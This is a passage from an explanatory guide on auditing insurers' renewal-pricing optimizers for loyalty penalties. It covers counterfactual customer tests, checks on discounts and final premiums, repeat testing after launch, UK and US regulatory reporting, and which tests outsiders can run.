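The auditor has to shuffle all the details together, because if only tenure is shuffled, the program may still use policy age to identify loyal customers. A neural network's prices can also change slightly each time it is trained, so the auditor should first retrain it several times on the original records to measure this chance variation.

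The rerun will miss a penalty that people build into the limits by hand, such as a lower cap on increases for groups that a manager expects to leave, so the auditor also has to find out how the insurer chose each limit.

### Testing final premiums and discounts

Customers may not pay the price the optimizer produces, since discounts, minimum premiums and rounding can change it afterward. In its priorities for insurers, the FCA tells firms to "monitor that their products and services deliver what has been promised to consumers". To do that, the insurer has to test the whole calculation, including these adjustments.

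The auditor copies a real customer's record, removes the loyalty status from the copy, and runs both records through every stage of pricing. In the invented Australian example, the loyal customer paid A$990 and a newer customer who cost the same to insure paid A$1,030. The loyal customer's premium was only 3.9% lower, despite an advertised discount of 10%.

The auditor has to remove every input that reflects loyalty from the copy of the customer's record, including years with the insurer, past renewals and anything derived from them. If the auditor removes only the discount, the optimizer will still price the copy as a loyal customer, with an initial premium of A$1,100, and the test will show that the discount delivers exactly 10%.

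Some copies will describe impossible customers, such as a new customer with six past renewals. A model may give odd results for such a record because its training data contained none like it. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing the copy with real new customers.

An insurance group can keep loyal customers in a more expensive company or brand, so the auditor also has to find out what the customer would have paid anywhere in the group, including charges for add-ons and for paying in installments.

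### Repeating the tests after launch

A system that passes an audit before launch can fail one later, even if nobody changes the model. Suppose everyone in the two-group example now pays $900, and the insurer lets prices rise by at most 5%. Inert customers pay $945, a gap of $45. If the insurer raises the limit to 20%, the same model charges them $1,050, a gap of $150.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, made a more general version of this point to state regulators in August 2026. According to the NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic said that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. Insurers should decide in advance which changes will lead to another review. For a renewal optimizer, these would include a new cost or demand model, a change to any limit or discount, and an update from a software vendor.

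Imsirovic also said that monitoring should lead to action, and that a dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to changes. An auditor can ask for an example of a test that found a problem and led the insurer to change its prices. Human review needs a similar check, because a manager who approves every recommendation may lack the time, information or authority to question them. The auditor should look for a case in which someone questioned one.

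Regulators also need repeated data, and Britain has cut back what it collects. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) deleted three pricing returns from April 2026, though the main ones remain. Two of the three covered closed books, which are groups of policies no longer sold to new customers. Inert customers tend to end up in these books, so high margins there may now be harder to spot. Further changes to the reporting of pricing practices took effect in June and July, according to the FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026).

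### Which tests outsiders can run

Journalists, researchers and consumer groups can run some of these tests if they have the right records, but others require the insurer's software.

| Test | Evidence | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system maximizes | Settings, reward and run logs | The insurer or a regulator |
| Markups by tenure | Price, expected cost and tenure for each offer | Anyone with policy-level data |
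| Markups by chance of renewal | The same, plus predictions at a common price | The insurer or a regulator, unless the predictions are public |
| Matched customers | Price, expected cost, cover and sales channel | Anyone with policy-level data |
| Equal demand | The optimizer, its models and the full portfolio | The insurer, or a regulator with access to the code |
| Final premiums and discounts | A working copy of the whole system | The insurer, or a regulator with access to the code |
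| Repeat tests | Dated versions of the system and earlier results | Depends on the test |

Outsiders rarely have policy-level data like Maryland's. A consumer group that doesn't know an insurer's expected costs could still collect renewal notices from volunteers and request new-customer quotes for the same people. In Britain, a renewal price above a matching quote from the same insurer and sales channel would suggest a breach. In most US states, it would only be a reason to investigate further, because an outsider could not tell whether the two prices reflected the same estimate of risk.

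Insurers often respond to requests for their models and data by calling them trade secrets. The NAIC tells states to consider confidentiality where their laws allow it, so a regulator may be able to inspect a system the public cannot see. An insurer can also publish results without its code. A table of average markups by tenure, or of premiums before and after the equal-demand rerun, would reveal little about how its models work.

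When a vendor owns the optimizer, the insurer may not have the code or the contractual right to run these tests. An NAIC working group has proposed that certain vendors register if their data or models directly affect consumers, though it was considering narrower requirements after industry comments, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Vendors' filings would get the same confidentiality as insurers' trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. The proposal would therefore help regulators more than outside researchers.

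An insurer can also keep its own audit confidential, as IAG did with its privileged report on its pricing. A specification can make this less likely by requiring the insurer to run the tests on a fixed schedule, as part of ordinary pricing work, and to give the results to the regulator.
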